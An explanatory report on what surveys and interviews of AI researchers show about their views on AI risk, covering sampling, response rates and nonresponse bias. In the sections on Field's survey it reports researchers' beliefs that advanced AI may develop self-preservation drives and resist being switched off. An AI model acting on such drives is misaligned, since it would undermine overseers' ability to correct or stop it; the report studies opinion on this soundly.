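# What surveys and interviews of AI researchers show about their views on risk

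## The main studies and the puzzle they pose

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of experts, who gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligent machines would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Since 2016, other teams have asked similar questions of thousands of researchers and interviewed more than a hundred at length.

Two of the largest surveys are hard to reconcile. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The median estimate of the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5% for two wordings of the question and 10% for a third. About eight months later, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to name the one thing about AI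 that most worried them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to that survey. Only 3.4% of the written answers to this question concerned existential risk, fewer than concerned malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) or job losses (7.1%).

Both results can be true of the same people. A researcher might see a 5% chance that AI ends in human extinction and be almost certain that it will fill elections with fake video. She would give 5% as her probability of extinction but may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, without contradicting herself. Nobody can tell from these surveys how many respondents think this way, because the two teams wrote to different lists of people and one person's answers can't be matched across the two surveys.

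Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, comparably severe loss of humanity's future or control over it. The 2023 survey question also covered futures in which people survive but never again run their own affairs. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, acknowledges in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues used a slightly wider category, fear of "catastrophic or irreversible harm" from advanced AI.

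### Surveys and interviews

In a survey, researchers ask many people a fixed set of questions, now usually through a web form, so that they can count or average the answers. Most of the questions are closed, so respondents pick an option or type in a number. Respondents answer open questions in their own words, and researchers have to sort those answers before counting them. The UCL team sorted 3,718 by hand into 51 categories. Answers to closed questions are much easier to compare from one year to the next, but respondents can't choose an answer the designers failed to think of.

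For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted 25 semi-structured interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. In this format, the interviewer has a fixed list of topics but can follow up freely, for example by asking a researcher who calls extinction far-fetched to explain why, and perhaps offering a counter-argument. The interviews covered whether AI will take over AI research, how companies and governments would respond, and which risks and rules follow. The interviewers also defined terms such as "intelligence explosion" when each first came up, which a web survey can do only if its designers foresee the confusion.

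The two methods feed each other. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey, tried out its new questions on researchers and students in interviews before sending them to thousands. In the other direction, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, started from 42 interviews that the researcher Vael Gates had conducted. He used a language model, Claude, to pull out the main objections to worrying about AI, and turned the top nine into statements for a survey. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.)

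### The studies

The 2023 survey belongs to a series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions each time. The 2024 results were not yet out when Grace wrote the FAQ. AI Impacts sent the 2016 and 2022 surveys to researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and added three more conferences and a journal in 2023. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each participant received a random selection of the questions. This is why the three wordings of the extinction question have 1,321, 661 and 655 answers rather than 2,778 each.

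For the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues looked for authors on arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before peer review. They regard an earlier American survey as more robust than most. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) describes that earlier survey, in which 2,352 authors at US institutions rated how likely AI was to have various good and bad effects. Bao, Calice and Brossard published the comparison between scientists and the general public as a journal article in 2025. In that comparison, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

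The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, polled its community for a report on the field's future. AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025) reports 475 respondents and a panel of 24 experienced researchers. About a fifth of the respondents were students and two thirds worked mainly in academia, according to AAAI (2025). The poll addresses existential risk only indirectly, through questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human abilities.

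Gates's interviews are the largest set of long conversations. Gates's *Interviews* reports 97 in total, 92 with people drawn at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML and five with people others had recommended. The first eleven published, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, took 40 to 60 minutes each over Zoom, and the interviewees were paid.

| Study | Fieldwork | People invited | Answers | Mode | Main question on risk |
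|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 213–232 on each of five repeated questions | Online survey | Probability that the long-run impact of advanced AI is extremely bad |
| ESPAI 2022 | June–August 2022 | Random half of 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | Online survey | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, two wordings |
| ESPAI 2023, Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | Online survey | The same, three wordings |
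| UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv, 2020–2024 | 4,260 analysed | Online survey | Greatest worry, in the respondent's own words |
| Bao and colleagues 2025, fieldwork in Bao | March–April 2022 | US-based corresponding authors of AI papers, 2010–2020 | 2,352 | Online survey | Likelihood of various harms and benefits |
| AAAI 2025 | Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 | The AAAI community | 475 | Survey | Acceptable risk or direct pursuit of AGI as the priority |
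| Field 2025 | Before February 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, also PhD students and safety researchers | 111 | Online survey | Agreement with nine statements about AI and its risks |
| Gates 2022 | February–March 2022 | Mostly authors of NeurIPS and ICML submissions | 97 | Semi-structured interviews | Reactions to arguments for existential risk |
| Field and colleagues 2026 | August–September 2025 | Researchers at leading AI companies and universities, among others | 25 | Semi-structured interviews | Risks of AI that automates AI research |

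Four of the nine studies (the first two ESPAI editions, Bao's survey and Gates's interviews) finished before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The newest answers are from September 2025, so the table doesn't reflect any later changes in researchers' views.

### Four things a study can measure

These studies measured at least four things: a probability, a ranking of worries, a policy preference and a chain of reasons. People often cite them as if they all measured a single quantity called concern.

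Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance expects it not to happen, but we can't tell from the number alone how much she minds that chance. In ESPAI 2023, 68.3% of respondents thought AI that outperforms human workers at every task was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Neither "hopeful" nor "frightened" describes the profession well, though these results offer some support for both.

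Respondents who rank dangers have to place some below others. The UCL survey asked for one greatest worry, and 3.4% of written answers named existential risk. The share of researchers who take that risk seriously could be far higher. AI Impacts instead had 1,345 respondents rate eleven troubling scenarios one at a time, so a person could mark all eleven as an extreme concern.

Researchers' policy preferences do not follow mechanically from the probability they assign to disaster. A researcher who puts extinction at 1% may still want much more money for safety research because so much would be lost, while another who puts it at 20% may want her own country to build the technology first. In ESPAI 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but there was no such agreement on speed. Slower progress over the next five years would have made 34.7% feel most optimistic,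 and faster progress 38.4%. In the AAAI poll, 77% put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, but it is hard to infer from that figure how likely they think disaster is.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least about a fifth of the sample must therefore have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since someone can think a danger is exaggerated and still want experts to watch it, but a report that gave only one of the two figures would badly misdescribe the people who hold both.

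Researchers may also give the same answer for very different reasons. Of two who both say 1%, one may think AGI is too far away to worry about, a statement that 42% of Field's respondents accepted. The other may expect AGI soon but think people can always switch off a system that misbehaves, a statement that 35% accepted. Rapid progress should change the first researcher's estimate but not the second's. Interviews are the natural way to learn these reasons, although agree–disagree statements can reveal some of them.

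### Belief and truth

These studies measure what researchers believe, and even an accurate survey could record mistaken beliefs. Grace and colleagues warn readers not to treat their respondents' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth. The respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that will shape AI's effects on the world.

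O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that ESPAI treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides the variety and uncertainty of their views. In the FAQ, Grace gives two reasons for collecting the guesses anyway. The first is that people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the answers show that this is false. That argument seems sound, since it requires the answers to be sincere but not accurate. Her second reason is that every policy on AI already rests on somebody's guess about the future, so it may as well draw on the guesses of well-informed people. This argument works only if AI researchers guess better than the other people a government might consult, which a survey of their opinions cannot establish.

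### From a list of names to a headline

Even as a record of belief, each figure depends on a series of steps. Somebody draws up a list of researchers, and some of them respond. They answer particular questions in a particular wording, with some idea of who is asking. Somebody then summarizes their answers as a number. Any step can introduce a distortion, and careful work at later steps often cannot remove it. For example, averaging the answers correctly does not make up for having surveyed the wrong people.

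The studies differ first in whom they surveyed. O'Donovan and colleagues found no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv that includes social scientists who study AI as well as engineers who build it. AI Impacts contacted people who had published at a handful of prestigious venues, and Bao contacted only corresponding authors in the United States. In both ESPAI 2023 and the UCL survey, most of the people invited did not reply, which could distort the results considerably if their views differ from those of the people who did.

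The people who ran these studies have views of their own. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They work in a department of science and technology studies, and they argue that the debate gives speculative dangers too much attention. Field ran his survey during a fellowship, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from that fellowship. None of this proves that these views or affiliations changed anyone's answers.

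Even the arithmetic in the last link involves choices. The 1,321 people who answered the most general of the three extinction questions in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers, which barely affect the median. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, uses neither figure in its abstract. It reports instead that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

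## Who counts as an AI researcher

AI researchers, unlike doctors, need no licence, and nobody keeps a register of them. Each survey team therefore builds its own sampling frame, the list from which it chooses whom to invite. The survey excludes any researcher missing from that list and may include answers from people who don't belong on it.

Most of the large surveys identify researchers by their papers. A survey team chooses which sources and years to search for AI papers, and whether to count every author or only some. It then finds email addresses, removes duplicates, and writes to everyone left or to a random sample. These choices can exclude people by accident. For example, a researcher who spent 2022 building a product and published nothing that year was not on the 2023 ESPAI list, however well she knew the field.

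### Five ways to draw up a list

Grace and colleagues used the narrowest definition of an AI researcher. Their 2023 list includes everyone they could find who had published in 2022 in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) or at one of five leading conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI. This covers the technical core of the field but leaves out people who publish only at specialist conferences on language, vision or robotics. The list includes every co-author, however junior, and respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years.

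Within this core, the choice of venue seems to matter little. Authors from the two original conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and authors from the venues added in 2023 differed by only about three months on when AI would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The detailed comparison covers forecasts of dates, though, so it is only indirect evidence about views on risk.

O'Donovan and colleagues sampled a much broader group. They collected 43,325 papers that appeared on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in the categories for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and language. Some of the people who wrote these papers are scientists who only apply AI tools in their own fields. When asked how much their jobs involved AI, 75% of respondents answered "mostly" and 20% "somewhat", while 32 people said not at all.

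For the American survey, Bao searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers from 2010 to 2020 that mentioned any of a long list of AI terms. She kept the corresponding authors (those who handle correspondence about a paper) at US institutions. The list could therefore include someone who last worked on AI in 2011 but not someone who entered the field in 2021. Respondents had been in academia for almost 15 years on average. About half worked in computer and information science and 19% in medical sciences, and some named more than one field. Bao excluded the 5.1% who said their work had nothing to do with AI, along with people in the arts and humanities, which left 2,199 respondents.

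To compare these scientists with the public, Bao, Calice and Brossard sorted each sample into groups with similar patterns of answers. Among scientists, 40.9% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues also give the shares for the other groups: 20.6% of scientists and 4.4% of the public were positive about AI, 9.5% of scientists and 25.3% of the public were sceptical, and 28.8% of scientists and 45.9% of the public were "ambiguous". Very few people in either sample were indifferent. Bao found that scientists and the public perceived similar levels of risk but that scientists expected more benefit, so a survey that asked only about dangers would have missed most of the difference between them.

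The AAAI poll reached people with a tie to one society, a narrower group than "AI researchers" suggests, and did not use a list of papers to find them. Of its 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable. These results are compatible, because someone can expect AGI to arrive eventually by a route that nobody has found yet. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the choice of respondents affected the results.

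Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* uses the broadest definition. It draws on a survey of 1,013 US-based "AI experts" in the second half of 2024. Pew compiled a list of authors and presenters from 21 conferences, including NeurIPS and a conference on fairness and accountability, but also business events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. Pew counts expertise in AI's business applications, social impacts and ethics as well as in technical subjects. A bank executive who gave a talk about chatbots could qualify, so it would be a mistake to report these results as the views of AI researchers.

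Pew Research Center warns that the answers represent only the experts who responded, because there are no reliable figures for weighting them. It also gives a margin of sampling error of 3.1 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for errors in who was included on the list of experts.

| Survey | What put a person on the list | Region | People found | Addresses emailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
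| Grace and colleagues (ESPAI 2023) | A 2022 paper at one of six venues | Worldwide | About 21,800 | 20,066 |
| O'Donovan and colleagues (UCL survey) | An arXiv paper in one of four categories, 2020–2024 | Worldwide | 165,226 | 99,516, chosen at random |
| Bao | Corresponding author of an AI paper, 2010–2020 | United States | 35,833 | 35,833, of which 6,178 bounced |
| Pew Research Center | A paper or talk at one of 21 conferences, 2023–2024 | United States | 8,377 | 7,933 |

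### How far the people alone can move the answer

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. On ESPAI's most general extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The lowest published summit answer was 5%, the same as the ESPAI median.

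Disagreement between the two groups is unsurprising, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand is unlikely to build a career around preventing it or to be invited to such a meeting. But the fivefold gap between the medians is not a clean measure of this selection, because the questions also differed. ESPAI asked about catastrophes caused by AI, while the summit question allowed any cause, including nuclear war. ESPAI also specified "severe" disempowerment. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not even make the future bad.

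The summit survey also came more than two years later, and some attendees answered after reading the agenda and one another's memos. The deadline probably explains little of the gap, because when Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about the next 100 years, the median was again 5%.

Ezra Karger and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in 2022 by asking several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues' summary, the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. The median therefore varied about twelvefold depending on who was asked, even though the question was the same. The main difference was between the superforecasters and the two expert groups, which were too small to tell apart. The 95% interval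 for the AI experts' median alone ran from 0.49% to 10%.

Surveys that sample similar groups of researchers and ask similar questions can still get different results. ESPAI's median probability for "extremely bad" long-run outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. When Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked NeurIPS and ICML authors about the same range of outcomes in 2019, the median was 2%. A gap of three percentage points between two surveys is therefore weak evidence that their populations differ.

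The presence of a few committed safety researchers in the sample also doesn't easily explain ESPAI's results. If one respondent in twenty had answered like the summit attendees and the rest like the ESPAI sample, the mean would have risen only from 16.2% to about 17.1%, and the median would hardly have changed.

In the UCL survey, 3.4% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 5% of those who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment (getting AI to pursue what people want), compared with 1% of those who don't. So even if everyone in the sample had thought AGI was inevitable, the figure would have been near 5%. The breadth of the arXiv list may have lowered the result somewhat, but it cannot explain much of the difference from ESPAI.

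### Two pictures of AI

Field's survey comes closest to showing which beliefs separate researchers who worry about AI risk from those who don't. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Besides the NeurIPS authors, he wrote to about 100 PhD students, roughly 20 LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers in his fellowship. Participants needed a published paper, graduate-level training in machine learning, or at least a year of professional experience in it.

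Academics made up 66.3% of the sample, industry staff 16.3% and safety researchers 9.3%. These percentages fit a total of 86 answers, which would mean 14 people from industry and eight safety researchers. But the averages for the safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven in that group.

Participants rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found that their answers tended to follow two patterns. People who saw AI as a controllable tool expected future systems to have no goals of their own, thought people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, considered catastrophic risks overstated, and wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

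These are clusters of correlated beliefs, and Field did not sort his respondents into two camps. Many people probably hold some beliefs from each cluster. The professions differed little on self-preservation, for instance, where safety researchers averaged 3.71 out of 5, academics 3.35 and industry staff 3.36. They differed much more on whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI (1.29, 2.93 and 2.71) and on whether catastrophic risks are overstated (1.57, 3.27 and 3.57).

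If that pattern held in a larger sample, the key disagreement would be over whether people can control advanced AI. Many researchers already accept that an advanced system may try to preserve itself, but they expect people to be able to stop it. A safety researcher who wants to change their minds would do better to explain why an off switch might fail than to argue that machines will have drives such as self-preservation.

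### Does knowledge raise concern?

Before showing the statements, Field asked participants how well they knew eight technical terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety. The safety terms were these:

- the alignment problem, how to ensure that AI reliably pursues human values and interests
- scalable oversight, methods for supervising systems that become more capable than people
- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on
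- coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

A third of participants had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. For the other three terms, the shares were 58%, 63% and 77%. In the results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and at least 37% knew a little about it, so the abstract is wrong to say that only 21% had heard of it. Some machine-learning terms were unfamiliar too. For example, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of how machines learn from data.

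People who knew the safety terms tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. This correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, though Field calls the link between familiarity and concern strong. He suggests some scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the research, rather than from disagreeing with it.

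The causation could easily run the other way. A researcher who starts to worry about AI will read about the subject and learn its vocabulary, while one who finds the idea silly has little reason to. The sample also included seven or eight safety researchers, who know the terms because of their jobs and were far less inclined than the others to call the risks overstated. In a sample of fewer than a hundred, they could produce a good part of a correlation this weak, and the paper doesn't report the correlation without them.

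The terms Field tested also come from only one side of the debate. People may know them because they already agree with that side, just as people who can define transubstantiation are more likely than others to be Catholic. A fairer test of knowledge would have included the main criticisms of the safety literature. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. In the sample, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although 63% had little or no familiarity with instrumental convergence. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% held the belief without knowing the term well.

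Field's survey included an experiment that could, in principle, show whether knowledge raises concern. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts and asked for ratings of the nine statements before and after reading. Three texts were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI with no mention of AGI or existential risk. If knowledge raises concern, people who read the warnings should have become more concerned than those who read the article. Concern rose slightly overall, but Field found no clear effect of any text.

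That is weak evidence against the idea that a little exposure makes people worry. Only 87 participants got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and one participant dismissed the text as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A student who spends months on the technical literature might react differently from a busy engineer who reads one alarming excerpt.

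ESPAI shows the same pattern in a much larger sample. Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the question gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought about it little. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worried people may think about the subject more.

The appendix also reports a more dramatic but unreliable comparison, in which 71% of those who had thought more put the chance of extremely bad outcomes above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The appendix also lists the first group's median for the same outcome as 5%, which is incompatible with the 71% figure.

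Researchers who worry about AI risk may read more about it because they are already worried, or the reading may make them worry. The evidence fits the first explanation at least as well as the second, and both may be true. Separating them would require measuring researchers' views before and after they study the subject in depth, preferably with random assignment to study it. Until that is done, surveyors can't assume that better-read respondents are better informed and adjust everyone else's answers towards theirs.

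### Companies, languages and engineers

O'Donovan and colleagues chose arXiv partly because researchers outside universities use it. Even so, 77% of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% were in industry or the public sector. In Bao's survey, 16.5% of respondents were scientists and engineers in industry. ESPAI reached many company researchers through their conference papers, but those researchers were less likely than academics to reply.

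Surveys that compare researchers in academia and industry have found mostly small differences. In ESPAI, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% in both groups. Researchers in industry were slightly more hopeful about the long run, with a median probability of 12.75% for an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that company researchers were more likely than university researchers to think the public worries too much about AI's risks. Company researchers also more often named hype (7% versus 4%) or jobs (9% versus 7%) as their greatest worry, and almost none of them named environmental damage. The team reports no difference between the two groups on existential risk. On training data, 47% of university researchers and 43% of company researchers would require explicit permission from the original creators.

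However, "industry" is a broad category that includes both researchers who train the largest models at Anthropic or OpenAI and researchers who predict demand for a supermarket chain. Frontier companies keep much of their work secret, and employees who publish nothing will not appear on any list of authors. These employees may know about new capabilities months before outsiders do, which could make them more or less worried. They have also chosen to work there and often own shares in the company, so their answers would need careful interpretation even if someone managed to survey them. The equal medians in ESPAI are almost no evidence of what this group thinks.

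The surveys also have gaps in language and geography. Bao and Pew surveyed only people in the United States. The UCL survey was worldwide, and respondents named 92 countries, but the questionnaire was in English, as were the papers used to compile the list of people to survey. A quarter of those who gave their country worked in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China, one of the two largest centres of AI research. Researchers who publish mainly in Chinese, Japanese or Korean had little chance of taking part.

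In ESPAI, respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median probability of 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment, twice the median of those who took theirs in Europe or North America. Better coverage of Asia might therefore raise the overall figure. But many of these respondents may have moved abroad, and all of them had published at international venues, so their views may differ from those of researchers who stayed in Asia and have not published at such venues.

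Engineers who build and maintain AI products are probably the largest group that these surveys miss, because few of them write papers. Pew could reach those who speak at business conferences, and Field contacted a few through LinkedIn, but neither method reaches ordinary members of product teams. A journalist can reasonably leave product engineers out when reporting that "AI researchers" give extinction a 5% chance, but not when attributing that number to "the people building AI", because that phrase includes many engineers who weren't surveyed.

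## Who answers and who does not

In October 2023, AI Impacts emailed 20,066 researchers, and more than 17,000 of them did not answer any questions. The following summer, the UCL team invited 99,516 people and analysed 4,260 questionnaires. If those who did not reply think differently from those who did, the results misrepresent the field, an error called nonresponse bias. ESPAI's critics are particularly worried about this because people who fear AI may be keener than most to answer questions about its future.

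### One survey, several response rates

The response rate is the share of invited people who answer. One survey can have several response rates, depending on what counts as an answer and whether the total includes invitations that never arrived.

The UCL team (O'Donovan and colleagues) invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 (7.6%) started the questionnaire and 5,318 (5.3%) finished it. They analysed only finished questionnaires from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which left 4,260 (4.3%). They report a response rate of 7.6%, citing a standard formula that also counts partly completed questionnaires.

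Grace and colleagues report a 15% response rate for ESPAI 2023. They divided the 2,778 people who answered at least one question by the 18,459 working email addresses, leaving out 1,607 that bounced or failed. Every percentage in the table is instead a share of all the people emailed, so that the two surveys can be compared.

| Stage | UCL survey | ESPAI 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed | 99,516 | 20,066 |
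| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Answered at least one question | – | 2,778 (13.8%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | varies by question |

If we count only finished questionnaires, ESPAI's response rate was about two and a half times that of the UCL survey. The AI Impacts FAQ shows a wider gap, 15% against 4%, because the 15% includes anyone with a working address who answered at least one question, while the 4% includes only people who finished, consented and made it into the analysis. ESPAI's higher rate is unsurprising, since AI Impacts offered $50 and sent at least four reminders, while the UCL team offered nothing and sent two.

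Neither response rate is unusual for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, though the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. About 8% of the American scientists Bao surveyed responded. A typical response rate doesn't guarantee an accurate result, since typical surveys may be biased too.

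### How silence becomes bias

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive a simple formula for the damage. The average opinion of everyone invited is a weighted average of two groups, the people who answer and the people who don't. Subtracting it from the average of those who answer gives the bias:

bias = (share not answering) × (mean of those who answer − mean of those who do not)

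The response rate affects only the first factor. Groves and Couper illustrate this with an imaginary survey of spending on clothes, in which respondents average $201. If 95% of people respond and the rest average $501, the survey result is $15 too low. If only 60% respond but the rest average $228, the result is $10.80 too low, so the survey with the lower response rate is more accurate. The error is large, at $120, only when 40% of people don't respond and those people average $501.

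In ESPAI 2023, roughly 40% of respondents (38% to 51%, depending on the question) gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something comparably bad. The response rate was 15%. If only 20% of nonrespondents would have given such an answer, the true share would be 23%, and the survey would overstate it by 0.85 × 20, or 17 percentage points. If nonrespondents would have answered just like respondents, there would be no bias, even at this response rate.

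The formula also shows that the difference between the two surveys' response rates matters less than it seems to. About 85% of the people invited to take ESPAI did not respond, compared with about 96% for the UCL survey. If respondents and nonrespondents differed in opinion by the same amount in both surveys, the bias in ESPAI would be only about a ninth smaller. At such low response rates, the bias depends mostly on how much the two groups' opinions differ, which can't be determined from the survey answers.

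Evidence on whether low response rates bias survey results is mixed. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that could check survey results against better data, in which response rates and bias were barely correlated. It also describes an experiment in which Pew ran the same questions twice, once with a 25% response rate and once, after much more effort, with 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable in 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight points in the other seven. However, *Against All Odds* cites a newer analysis of 69 papers, which found that surveys with lower response rates tended to be more biased.

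Opinions also differ on how high a response rate should be. In the comments on Katja Grace's forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a critic who writes as "lilly" pointed out that leading medical journals ask for response rates above 60% or 65%. A survey can meet that standard and still be misleading. According to the National Research Council, a Belgian health survey with a response rate of 61.4% gave an estimate of poor health 19% lower than the census figure, presumably because sick people were less likely to take part.

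### How much selection would it take?

In the same discussion, lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't worried about AI, may therefore have ignored the survey, and would have answered it differently. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied by asking how large the effect would have to be, which can be calculated exactly.

Call a researcher concerned if she gives at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Let *p* be the true share of concerned researchers among those invited, and suppose they answer *k* times as often as the others. Concerned and unconcerned people then turn up among the respondents in the ratio *kp* to 1 − *p*, so the share of concerned respondents is *q* = *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). Solving for the true share gives:

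*p* = *q* / (*q* + *k*(1 − *q*))

When 40% of respondents are concerned, the true share among all the researchers invited is 25% if concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others, and 18% if they were three times as likely. Since the overall response rate was 15%, the second case means that about 33% of concerned researchers responded and 11% of the rest.

Without any assumption about *k*, the survey shows only that between 6% and 91% of the invited researchers were concerned. Of the 15% who answered, 40% were concerned, which is 6% of everyone invited. The lower bound assumes that none of the other 85% were concerned, and the upper bound assumes that all of them were.

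These limits are too wide to be useful, and neither extreme is believable. The best-known finding, from Grace and colleagues, is that 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes. A fairly small difference in response rates could overturn it. Let *q* be that 57.8% share, and let *k* be the response rate of people who would say 5% or more, divided by the response rate of everyone else. People who would say 5% or more are no longer a majority of those invited once *k* exceeds *q* / (1 − *q*), which is 0.578 / 0.422, or about 1.37. That threshold is reached if a little over 17% of them answered the survey and a little under 13% of the others did. The median of 5% depends on the same condition, because it requires at least half of the group to say 5% or more.

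| How much more often concerned people answer (*k*) | True share if 40% of respondents are concerned | True share if 57.8% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 40% | 58% |
| 1.25 | 35% | 52% |
| 1.37 | 33% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 31% |

Christiano considers a *k* of three implausible and would be surprised by two. The invitation described the topic as progress in AI, so an opinion about risk could affect the decision to take part only indirectly. He adds that an indirect effect that large would face what statisticians call the piranha problem. Dozens of traits are loosely connected with answering surveys. If each doubled the response rate, their effects would interfere with one another, so few of them can be that strong.

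Christiano guesses that the response rates of concerned researchers and others differed by a factor of up to about 1.5 in either direction, which is roughly how much rates differed between demographic groups. That would put the true share of concerned researchers between 30% and 50%. He thinks other sources of error are too large to justify demanding more precision.

That seems a fair defence of the claim that a large minority of researchers takes catastrophe seriously, but not of the claim that most see at least a 5% chance of it. The majority would disappear if researchers who see such a chance were more than 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others, and one of the survey's defenders regards a ratio of 1.5 as ordinary. At that ratio, the share would fall from 58% to 48% and the median would drop below 5%, though probably not far below.

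Grace's point that some AI researchers worry holds no matter how much more likely worried researchers were to respond, because about a thousand respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Evidence that the selection was mild

AI Impacts argues that its 5% median did not result from researchers deciding whether to respond based on their views about risk. It first points out that the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and mentioned neither risk nor extinction, so most recipients had little reason to accept or decline because of their views on catastrophe.

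The emails did not fully disguise the survey, because they linked to earlier editions and named some of the authors and their institutions. ESPAI had also received a lot of publicity by 2023. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages did not discuss extinction at length, and that a trial of different sponsor logos made no clear difference to response rates. It also points out that the 2016 edition, run when the organisation was almost unknown, had a slightly higher response rate and the same 5% median for extremely bad outcomes. If growing fame had been attracting worried researchers, the median should have risen, unless sceptics had also become keener to take part or researchers overall had become less worried.

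#### Payment

AI Impacts also offered people $50 to take the survey, which gave those with no interest in AI risk a reason to answer. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, so the payment worked out at nearly $190 an hour. If all 2,778 respondents had claimed the $50, the total would have been about $139,000.

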